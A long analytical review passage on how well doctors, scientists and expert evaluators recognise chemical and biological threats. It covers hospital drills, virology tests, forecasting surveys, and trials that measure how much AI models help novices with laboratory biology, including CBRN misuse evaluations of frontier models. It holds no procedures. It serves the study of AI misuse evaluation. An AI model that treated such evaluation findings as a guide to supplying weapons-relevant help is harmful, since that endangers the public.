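The schools said they left the subject out because their curriculum was already full, their regulator did not require it, or it belonged in postgraduate training. One argued that a doctor's chance of ever seeing a case was tiny and that junior doctors would not have to manage one alone. Another admitted that the omission was largely an oversight and said the survey had prompted a review.

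Attacks are rare, which gives doctors good reason to consider ordinary causes first when they see a patient. It is a weaker reason to leave the signs of an attack out of a curriculum, because doctors who have learned them can still decide that an attack is improbable. Green and colleagues carried out their survey more than five years before the Salisbury poisonings, and some schools may have changed their teaching since.

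### Written cases

In *Ability of physicians to diagnose and manage illness due to category A bioterrorism agents*, Cosgrove, Perl and colleagues (2005) tested 631 physicians from 30 American training programmes in internal medicine between July 2003 and June 2004. Category A is the CDC's label for the biological agents that concern it most. The physicians read short descriptions of patients online, some with anthrax, botulism, plague or smallpox and others with common conditions that resemble these diseases. They chose a diagnosis and a course of action, worked through a teaching module, and then took a second test.

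| Disease | Correct diagnosis before teaching | Correct management before teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 70.5% | 17.0% |
| Smallpox | 50.7% | 14.6% |
| Botulism | 49.6% | 60.2% |
| Plague | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| Average | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Average after teaching | 79.0% | 79.1% |

The physicians were best at diagnosing anthrax. CIDRAP's *Physicians falter on test of bioterrorism awareness* attributes their ability to tell it from other kinds of pneumonia to publicity about the 2001 letters. If that is right, a recent attack teaches some doctors the signs of the disease, as well as raising the probability they assign to it at the start.

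Physicians who diagnosed a disease correctly did not always manage it correctly. Seven in ten identified anthrax, but fewer than two in ten managed it correctly. With botulism, more physicians managed the patient correctly than identified the disease. This can happen when the symptoms are enough to determine the right care, as with a toxidrome.

Fully qualified specialists did better than doctors in training, but doctors late in their training did no better than those at the start. Ordinary hospital work evidently taught them little about these diseases, as one would expect if they never saw a patient with one.

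The rise from 46.8% to 79.0% after a single online module is large, but physicians were tested soon after the lesson, so it does not show how much they would remember a year later. Measuring retention would require retesting the same physicians without warning after several months and comparing them with similar doctors who had not taken the module. The first test may also have contributed to the rise, since physicians who have just struggled with a smallpox case on a test will read the next lesson on it more carefully.

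The physicians also knew they were taking a module on bioterrorism, as CIDRAP points out, although they had been told the illnesses might have other causes. The module's subject prompted them to consider a deliberate attack, which doctors in Washington and Salisbury needed to think of unprompted. The 46.8% is therefore probably higher than the same physicians would have scored with the same patients in an ordinary clinic.

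A higher rate of correct diagnosis is only useful if false alarms do not rise as fast. Suppose that before teaching, a physician correctly suspects a rare disease in 46.8% of the patients who have it and wrongly suspects it in one in 1,000 of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

0.468 ÷ 0.001 = 468

Suppose that after teaching the physician recognises 79% of the cases, but wrongly suspects the disease in one in 500 of the other patients. The ratio is now 0.79 ÷ 0.002 = 395. The physician misses fewer cases than before, but each suspicion is slightly weaker evidence. The false-alarm rates in this example are invented. A test with a few ordinary cases cannot measure such low rates, because it would take many thousands of ordinary patients to tell one in 1,000 from one in 500.

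A written case is also easier to diagnose because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. In December 2025, Armitage gave 18 such cases to four AI models, ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. None of the models had to notice a rash, ask where the patient had been, or decide which of 40 people in a waiting room to see first. Two of them ranked the correct diagnosis first in all 18 cases, and the other two did so in 16. On the five cases that involved Category A agents, the models scored between 60% and 100%, a difference of only two correct answers.

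### Actors in the emergency department

New York City's health department tested hospitals under more realistic conditions. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 drills at 49 hospitals between December 2015 and May 2016. In each drill, an actor walked into the emergency department while an evaluator watched from inside. Up to two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. In 53 drills the actor had a painted-on rash and reported a recent fever and a trip to Europe, which suggested measles. In the other 42 the actor reported fever, respiratory symptoms and travel to the Middle East, which suggested MERS, a dangerous viral infection.

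Staff passed if they gave the patient a mask and isolated them, and did not have to name the disease. They passed 78% of the drills overall. The pass rate was 83% for MERS and 74% for measles, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Staff typically took a minute and a half to provide a mask and eight and a half minutes to isolate the patient, although the slowest isolation took 57 minutes. Nineteen of the 49 hospitals failed at least one drill.

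Staff asked about recent travel in 81 of the drills and passed 88% of those. They passed three of the other 14 (21%). Asking one routine question may help staff recognise a threat more than detailed knowledge of rare diseases would. The drills do not prove this, because staff who were already alert or less busy may have been more likely both to ask the question and to isolate the patient. The result is consistent with the 2001 cases in Washington, where the most useful fact about the sick postal workers was where they worked.

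Asking about travel was not always enough, as evaluators noted on several occasions that staff were unsure whether travel to Europe counted as a risk. The measles patients had a visible rash, yet staff isolated them no more often than the MERS patients. Foote and colleagues suggest that staff found the Middle East easier to recognise as a warning sign. They also say that the painted rash may not have convinced everyone.

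Even when staff recognised a possible threat, they did not always take the right precautions. Staff isolated 76 patients. They put a warning sign outside the room for 70% of these patients and wore the recommended protective equipment for 74%. Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands.

American hospitals in general would probably do worse than these results suggest. The drills followed the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when New York had already sent its hospitals guidance on suspicious infections and run similar exercises. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, so their managers knew that an actor would come at some point. The times were close to those in an earlier analysis of Ebola drills, in which staff took a median of nine minutes to isolate the patient. This suggests that hospitals can maintain a reasonable speed when they are tested repeatedly, but it doesn't show how long that speed would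 last if the tests stopped.

### Chemical cases

A chemical counterpart to Cosgrove's test is hard to find. Instructors who teach courses on chemical incidents have tested how well those courses work, but usually with a few dozen people, and they have seldom asked participants to diagnose a patient.

*Assessment of the effectiveness of a course in major chemical incidents*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, probably comes closest to testing recognition. Thirty-four people, including 22 paramedics and six physicians, took a knowledge test before and after the course, and their average score rose from 46.3% to 69.5%. Scores improved both in the part on identifying a threat and in the part on the health effects of chemicals. The averages exclude seven of the original 41 participants, who missed one of the tests. The questions tested factual knowledge, not whether participants could recognise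 a patient exposed to chemicals.

Kim, Shin and colleagues created a simulation course in South Korea in 2019 and described it in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Chemical-Mass Casualty Incident Response Education Module (C-MCIREM)* (2021). The country already trained medical staff for disasters with many casualties, but had no programme focused on chemical ones.

Simulations with a single patient come closer to testing recognition. In *Cyanide Poisoning*, 20 doctors in emergency training and five medical students treated a simulated fire victim. Their average confidence in treating a patient who had inhaled smoke rose from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5. These ratings are also self-reported, but the participants had just practised the task they were rating.

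*Methamphetamine Lab Explosion* describes a simulation in which the patient was a child hurt in an explosion at an illegal drug laboratory. As a clue, the designers had an ambulance worker in the scenario develop symptoms too, much as crews in Tokyo did in 1995. Participants still had difficulty recognising that a toxic chemical was involved. For safety, the designers put no chemicals on the mannequin's clothes, so participants lacked the smell that might have alerted them in real life. No percentage is available for how many recognised the exposure, and only about 15 people gave feedback.

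Knowledge scores, confidence ratings and one difficult simulation are not enough to estimate how often clinicians recognise nerve-agent poisoning. There are few tests of whether clinicians recognise chemical poisoning, although one would be fairly easy to build. It could use Cosgrove's design, with descriptions of opioid overdoses, insecticide poisonings, strokes and seizures as the ordinary cases. The case reports from Salisbury show that opioid overdoses would be the most useful comparison.

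### What scientists have thought about

Scientists seldom see patients, but they may come across research that could help somebody do harm when they read a paper, review a grant application or supervise a student. They have to notice that the research could be misused before they can judge how serious the danger is.

In the mid-2000s, Brian Rappert, a social scientist, and Malcolm Dando, a biologist who moved into arms control, began to investigate this by holding seminars with thousands of life scientists, first at British universities and later in more than a dozen countries. They presented published experiments that had worried security specialists and asked whether the work should have been done, reviewed beforehand or published in full. After the first British seminars, they reported little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a serious threat or thought that research such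 as their own contributed to one. Few seemed familiar with the debate about dual-use research or with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Rappert and Dando could ask people to explain their answers, which a questionnaire rarely allows. But they had no scores, and in a group discussion a few confident speakers can make it hard to tell what the rest know. Their finding is best treated as a strong impression from many similar conversations.

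The results were rather different in a large American survey of life scientists, published in 2009 by the National Research Council (the research arm of the US National Academies) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The respondents, all AAAS members, on average put the chance of a bioterrorist attack somewhere in the world within five years at about 50%. About 15% said that concern about misuse had led them to change something in their work, for example by avoiding a project or collaboration, or by limiting what they shared.

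The survey went to 10,000 members, and about 20% replied. If none of the others had changed their work, the share among all 10,000 would be about 3%, not 15%. The true figure probably lies between the two, since a scientist who has given up a project over such fears has more reason than most to reply. The questionnaire also told respondents its subject, whereas Rappert and Dando could observe whether people raised it themselves. Americans had also lived through the anthrax letters. The two results are therefore compatible, since many scientists may express concern about misuse when asked but seldom think about it otherwise.

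Giulio Mancini and James Revill reviewed 142 life-science degree courses at 57 European universities in 2008. They found a specific module on biosecurity at only three of the universities, and it was optional at all three. A review like this can miss an hour spent on the subject within an ethics or microbiology course, but it suggests that most students could take a biology degree without any organised teaching on how others might misuse biology.

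Comparable figures for chemists are scarce. The OPCW has treated their awareness as a problem. In 2015 it supported the Hague Ethical Guidelines, in which chemists from more than 20 countries urged their profession to teach students about misuse, and its member states set up an advisory board on education and outreach. Much of the more recent work on chemists' awareness of the Chemical Weapons Convention describes workshops and teaching materials rather than measuring what chemists know. The official concern is evidence that people close to the subject thought awareness was low, but it does not show how low it was.

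Knowledge of the treaty would in any case be a poor measure of whether a chemist could recognise a threat. Novichoks were not on the treaty's lists in March 2018, and a chemist who had never read the treaty but knew how compounds of that family affect enzymes might have seen the danger much sooner than one who had memorised the lists.

The clearest evidence that experts can overlook how their own work might be misused comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022). The drug researchers on the team had decades of experience with such tools, but wrote that the idea that someone could misuse their software had never struck them until a conference invitation led them to consider it. They called themselves naive, and said they had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals but had thought that these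 applied to other people's work.

This is the testimony of a few people at one company, and people who publish such an admission are unusual. But they had no obvious reason to make themselves look careless, and their account fits what Rappert and Dando heard in seminars. These researchers had enough technical knowledge to understand the answer quickly once somebody asked the question.

### Vigilance on an ordinary day

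The percentages from these studies don't show that recognition improved, because each measures something different. The 22.6% in Florida is based on how health workers rated themselves, the 46.8% in Cosgrove's test on whether they named a disease, and the 78% in New York on whether they put a mask on a coughing stranger and found a separate room. A nurse could take those New York precautions without being able to name the disease or rating her own ability highly.

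The studies also differ in how strongly they prompt participants. Anyone filling in a questionnaire or working through a teaching module on bioterrorism is thinking about bioterrorism. The New York staff had no such warning on the day of a drill. But measles is a disease they might see anyway, and two drills in six months is far more often than any hospital should expect an attack.

That difference matters because people become worse at finding things they rarely find. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They still knew what the object looked like, but they had got used to answering no and gave up the search sooner. A doctor who last saw a suspicious case in a training course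 may be in a similar position, with such cases far rarer than one in 100.

No test can reproduce the rarity of an attack, because it would include almost no simulated cases. A health department could come closer by sending actors at long and irregular intervals, over years, without telling hospital managers when the programme had begun. This would be slow, since even 95 drills let New York estimate its overall pass rate only to within about eight percentage points. Each visit also took up staff time in a working emergency department, and hospitals would have to accept that an actor might delay care for somebody who was really ill.

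Unlike a doctor on an ordinary shift, the experts who question an AI model have been asked by their employer to look for dangerous answers, so it matters less whether they would have thought of the danger unprompted. Their performance depends more on whether they can tell a correct and useful step from a plausible mistake, which none of these surveys and drills tested. Specialists' scores on virology questions come closer, because they at least measure knowledge of the science. For evaluators, a test like Cosgrove's, with harmless and harmful examples mixed together, would be more informative than any measure of awareness or confidence.

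## Studies of specialists: how well expert judgement holds up

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, is the nearest thing to an examination for biological evaluators. They designed it to measure AI models, but they also gave it to virologists for an expert baseline. The virologists' scores are a rare measure of how broad a single specialist's knowledge is.

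### How much one virologist knows

The VCT has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with a picture, about practical problems in virology laboratories. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that argues for tighter limits on access to such skills, reports that 57 virologists helped develop the questions. Many came from problems the contributors had met in their own experiments, and the designers wanted questions that would be hard to answer with a search engine.

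The virologists who took the test answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet but not consult AI models or colleagues, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

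A score of 22% sounds as if virologists do not know virology, but the marking is severe. Each question has four to ten statements, and the answer counts only if the test-taker marks every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then:

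0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225

By the same calculation, o3's score corresponds to judging about 87% of statements correctly, and someone who tossed a coin for each statement would score under 2%. Assuming six independent statements is a simplification, but the calculation shows how a competent person can score 22%.

The format also resembles an evaluator's work, because an expert who reads a model's reply has to decide which of its statements are true. A single error can determine whether a plan would work. If virologists misjudge about one statement in five within their own specialty, they will misjudge something in most replies that are more than a few statements long.

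The low score suggests that expertise in virology is narrow. Somebody who has worked on influenza for ten years may never have used a method that another virus laboratory uses every week. But the score may also be low partly because of how the test was designed. The answer key is the judgement of a few specialists, and laboratories differ in their practices. The test-takers also worked alone, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague.

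Consulting colleagues could make experts much more accurate. If three virologists each judge 78% of statements correctly, make mistakes independently and go with the majority, they get about 88% of statements and 45% of whole questions right, slightly more than o3. Real colleagues often had the same teachers and so make the same mistakes, which would make the gain smaller. It is still a good reason to prefer a panel from several sub-fields to one distinguished expert.

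According to figures in AI Frontiers, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the virologists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and o1 89%, all before o3. Developers now report that their leading models score far above the experts, so o3's 43.8% is best treated as a minimum for current leading models.

When an evaluator disagrees with a model about a virology experiment, the evaluator may be wrong, and there may be nobody more reliable to ask. The case reports and surveys did not have this problem. In Salisbury, for example, Porton Down could eventually tell the doctors what the poison was. Zhang and colleagues think human experts are reaching the point where they can no longer reliably judge models' performance. An expert who marks a correct step as a mistake because it conflicts with how his own laboratory works will underrate the model's capability. In an evaluation for misuse, that error makes evaluators more likely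 to miss a dangerous capability.

### Whether specialists agree with one another

If nobody can check an expert's judgement against the truth, the next best check is whether another expert reaches the same judgement. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used the Delphi method to look for agreement among specialists. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. The method is meant to let people change their minds without deferring to the most senior participant.

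Boddie and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance of a large biological attack within ten years. They thought nobody could weigh the security risks of biological research without first judging how likely an attack was and how easily others could misuse legitimate work. The estimates ranged from very unlikely to nearly certain, so an average of them describes hardly anybody's opinion.

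Their result is discouraging for anyone who needs to estimate the probability of an attack, but less so for AI evaluation. The chance of an attack depends mostly on what hostile people want, and microbiologists have no special knowledge of that. Whether a written procedure would work is a narrower question, and specialists may agree on it much more often.

It is hard to establish how often graders of chemical or biological misuse agree, because no real agreement figure for them seems to be public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers agreement between graders and includes a sample sentence for developers to imitate, but the agreement coefficient in that sentence, 0.81, is an invented example.

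Computer security, a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how closely experts might agree on chemical and biological threats. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use risk in that field, three annotators rated the same items on a scale with several bands. On average, two annotators chose the same band for 52.5% of items and came within one band of each other for 86.8%. Exact agreement ranged from 49.1% to 58.9% depending on the pair. A developer who hired one of the three instead of another would therefore have got a different rating for about half of the items, though usually by only one band.

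The other comparison is a harmless task in biology. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts appraised papers on whether particular microbes cause cancer. No two experts gave the same answer on 26 of 336 multiple-choice items (7.7%) and 19 of 96 ratings (19.8%). Among the ratings, this was most common for a paper's overall score and its reliability. The experts found it easier to agree on what a paper contained than on how much it proved. Evaluators of AI models probably also find it harder to agree on the overall rating, which is the part developers act on.

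Percentages of agreement can also flatter the graders when dangerous answers are rare. Statisticians correct for this with a coefficient called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

If two graders each mark 90% of answers as harmless, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. They look reliable because most answers are easy, but they may still disagree on half or more of the answers that at least one of them considers dangerous. In *CyberDualEval*, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses averaged 0.65 across the three pairs of graders.

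Splitting the judgement into smaller parts is one way to raise agreement. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, three experts with matching academic backgrounds scored each sample on separate components of harm and gave an overall impression. The average sample took 1.47 hours, and each round of quality checks added 0.62 hours. Even without those checks, an expert would need nearly four working weeks for 100 answers, which helps explain why evaluators might settle for an overall impression from one reader.

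Agreement between experts is weaker evidence of good judgement than accuracy is. The paramedics in Salisbury had the same training and the same recent patients, so they agreed that the Skripals had probably taken opioids. Three virologists from similar laboratories could also agree on a wrong answer.

### Forecasts of what models would do

A developer who asks an expert whether a model is dangerous is asking for a prediction of what would happen if people used it, and predictions can be scored for accuracy. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

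The researchers asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI models reached various capabilities. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

Most participants predicted that AI would not match a top team until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that o3 already did, so most participants were wrong by at least five years. Many of them had estimated that this milestone would multiply the risk by five. A second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived by then too.

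The specialists misjudged AI more than biology. A virologist can know how hard the questions are without knowing how fast models are improving. The superforecasters did no better, though specialising in biology can't explain their error. The forecasts of an epidemic remain untested. Even if 2028 passes without one, that will be little evidence of whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

### A trial with 153 novices

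A high score on the VCT does not show that a model can help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give such help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers.

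The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals and safety training but no procedures. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease, which researchers use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance.

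That outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI models making completion much less likely, making no difference, or more than doubling the rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. Nine successes in total can't support a much stronger conclusion, since three more in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.38.

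Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and got at least as far as the other group at almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

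The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was looking for. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models used are also more than a year old. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

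### What the experts expected

Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. ("Wet lab" means a physical laboratory.)

| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
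| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result, and the biosecurity experts came between them and the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but the order held in more than three-quarters of their statistical resamples. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

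The virologists mostly erred by overestimating novices. Their opinion of AI models was similar to the superforecasters': they expected the models to add ten percentage points, and the superforecasters expected eight. But the virologists also thought that nearly a third of beginners would finish the work with a search engine. People who have done something for years often forget how hard it was to learn, and a virologist rarely sees a beginner who has no supervisor. If this explains the error, someone who has taught first-year laboratory classes might judge what a novice could do with a model's answer better than a more eminent researcher would.

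Specialists in the two forecasting studies also erred in opposite directions. They underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test and overestimated what people would achieve with them in a laboratory. An evaluator who made both errors would be surprised by each new model's scores and then overestimate what people could do with the model in a laboratory.

People who answer "what if" questions about a future capability may also not raise their risk estimates when it arrives. In the 2025 study, the median expert said that a model as good as a top team on the VCT would bring the annual risk to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues began their survey after a model had met that standard, yet their median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups had different members and the later survey used a slightly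 broader definition of an outbreak.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This revision was modest, given that they had expected the AI group to do far better than it did. It was reasonable if they thought a trial with mid-2025 models had little bearing on the risk in 2028.

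### Two other trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose result looks more favourable to AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group.

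With ten people, chance could easily produce this difference. If the model had no effect and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, three or more of those four would be in the AI group about 26% of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five participants with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three of five for the group without AI, but their counts (one success on the first attempt and one more on the second) add up to two.

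The researchers call the study a pilot and claim only that its results are consistent with uplift. A summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory is more confident, presenting the findings as showing ways in which AI can raise novices' skills. The researchers' observations are more useful than the pilot's evidence of uplift. An earlier version of the model, which could use video and sound, kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants found o1's instructions better, but often so long that they slowed the work down.

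Zhang and colleagues ran the third trial entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience typically did one long problem each, either with or without AI models. The problems came from eight sets of test questions, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

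Zhang and colleagues say that AI models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for the virologists. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but on one about molecular biology they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

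The comparison with experts is less fair than it appears, because the experts had at most half an hour per question and no AI. It shows that a novice with a model can outscore a virologist with little time and no model, but not that the novice understands the answer. Participants with AI could not tell their good answers from their bad ones, and scored only about 45% when they said they were 100% sure. They were still better calibrated than novices without AI, who scored about 35% when equally sure.

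| | Boston laboratory | Los Alamos laboratory | Computer-based problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| Success with AI and the internet | 5.2% | 60% on the first attempt | Just over 17% |
| Success with the internet only | 6.6% | 20% on the first attempt | About 5% |
| Main uncertainty | Only nine people completed the core tasks | Chance could easily explain the gap | Whether the skill carries over to a laboratory |

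All three trials concern biology, and chemistry has no comparable public trial.

### Why the trials can disagree

The two laboratory trials do not really conflict, because Los Alamos had so few participants that almost any true effect could have produced its result, including the modest one that Hong and colleagues estimated. Boston found no detectable effect on the main outcome, while the computer-based problems showed a large effect, and this is the difference that needs explaining.

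Part of the difference comes from what counted as success. In the computer-based trial, a participant who copied a correct answer from the screen had finished, whereas one in Boston still had to find the right materials, keep contamination out of the cells and notice when they looked unhealthy. Failure at any stage could prevent completion, so a model that helped with only some stages might not change the final result, and this seems to have happened. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, which the novices could not recognise as wrong. Participants using the models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

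Users also limited how much the models helped. Models working alone often scored higher than novices with models. On the molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that models scored alone. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. In Boston, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Anthropic's testers also noticed that less expert users of Mythos 5.1 carried its errors forward.

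The results also depend on what resources the control group has. In one of the computer-based problems, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). Part of a model's usual advantage may come from finding the right source, and that part disappears when participants already have it. That comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But the internet users in Boston had a similar resource in instructional videos, and both groups there named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

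Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift in a way that would make such trials easier to compare. They want every trial to test people alone, the model alone, and the two together, and to report a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

This is 0.79 for the main outcome in Boston, 3 for the first attempt at Los Alamos, and 5.4 for the VCT questions. They suggest that researchers choose in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, for example 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They reason that a miss does more harm than a false alarm here, whereas most behavioural scientists assume the reverse.

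By that example, the Boston trial is more reassuring than its lack of a significant result would suggest, because its upper limit of 2.62 is well below 5. But a ratio doesn't show the starting rate, and an uplift of 5 from one person in a million is very different from an uplift of 5 from one in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that every ethical trial has to use a harmless substitute for the task that people fear, and nobody knows how well performance on the substitute predicts performance on the real task. Developers who cite an uplift figure in a system card are also assuming that the substitute is a good predictor.

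### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trials have become part of an older argument about whether written instructions are enough. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of weapons programmes, argue that they are not. Both interviewed scientists and studied laboratory work instead of inferring a threat from published methods. They found that people with money, training and full documentation still failed or took years, because much of the necessary skill was practical knowledge that only particular teams had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley particularly emphasises organisation. Secrecy and bad management kept apart people who needed to learn from one another, and a programme could lose its skills when its staff left.

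*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson et al., 2014) reports a workshop at which participants also used the failures of past weapons programmes to show that there are intangible barriers to misuse as well as material ones. Aum Shinrikyo fits this pattern, since it had money and educated members but the strain it released in Kameido was one used in animal vaccines.

The International Security policy brief *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises American assessments for concentrating on narrow technical details and neglecting the social and scientific conditions that affect what terrorists can do. It adds that intelligence analysts have only limited and irregular contact with scientific advisers. On this view, an expert who checks only whether each step in a model's answer is correct also focuses too narrowly on technical details, because a correct text is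 a small part of a working programme.

The reply is that an AI model, unlike a manual, can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, roughly as an experienced colleague does. The VCT's questions are meant to test this kind of practical help, and models now do better on them than most virologists. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the company's GPT-5 model improved the efficiency of a routine laboratory procedure 79-fold. This is a developer's claim about its own product and covers only one procedure, but it concerns laboratory results rather than a written test. The historical cases also all predate such help.

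Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence for both sides. Of the people with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected, and the AI group did somewhat better. Growing cells was thought to depend on skills that a beginner learns from a mentor, such as keeping a sample sterile and seeing whether cells are healthy, so people can evidently learn at least some tacit knowledge from videos and conversation. But hardly anybody in either group completed the whole sequence, even with eight weeks and a laboratory stocked for them.

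Much of the disagreement may come from using "tacit knowledge" to mean several things. The sociologist Harry Collins separates knowledge that people could write down but have not, skill that resides in the body, and knowledge that belongs to a group and its way of working. A written test can cover only the first kind, because putting a trick of the trade into a multiple-choice question makes it explicit. Models are likely to be good at supplying that kind. The Boston trial also tested bodily skill, and found that models helped a little with one task.

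Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the knowledge of a group decisive, but neither the VCT nor any of the three trials tested it. Participants worked alone on separate tasks, with no colleagues to recruit, train or keep. Her claim therefore rests on historical cases, and the claim that models have weakened this barrier is extrapolated from individuals. A trial with teams would be more informative but much more expensive, and it would be harder to justify the closer it came to a real programme.

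## Evaluation reports: who tests AI models for chemical and biological misuse

The trials with novices took months. A developer about to release a model has less time, so it relies heavily on ratings from a small group of experts. The value of those ratings depends on who the experts were, and developers differ in how much they reveal about the experts they used.

### The experts behind the ratings

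Amazon describes its testing in unusual detail. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues report a study in which 527 people with little scientific training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, some with access to a pre-release AI model and others with only the internet. Amazon's researchers ran the study with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, and 67 specialists graded the plans.

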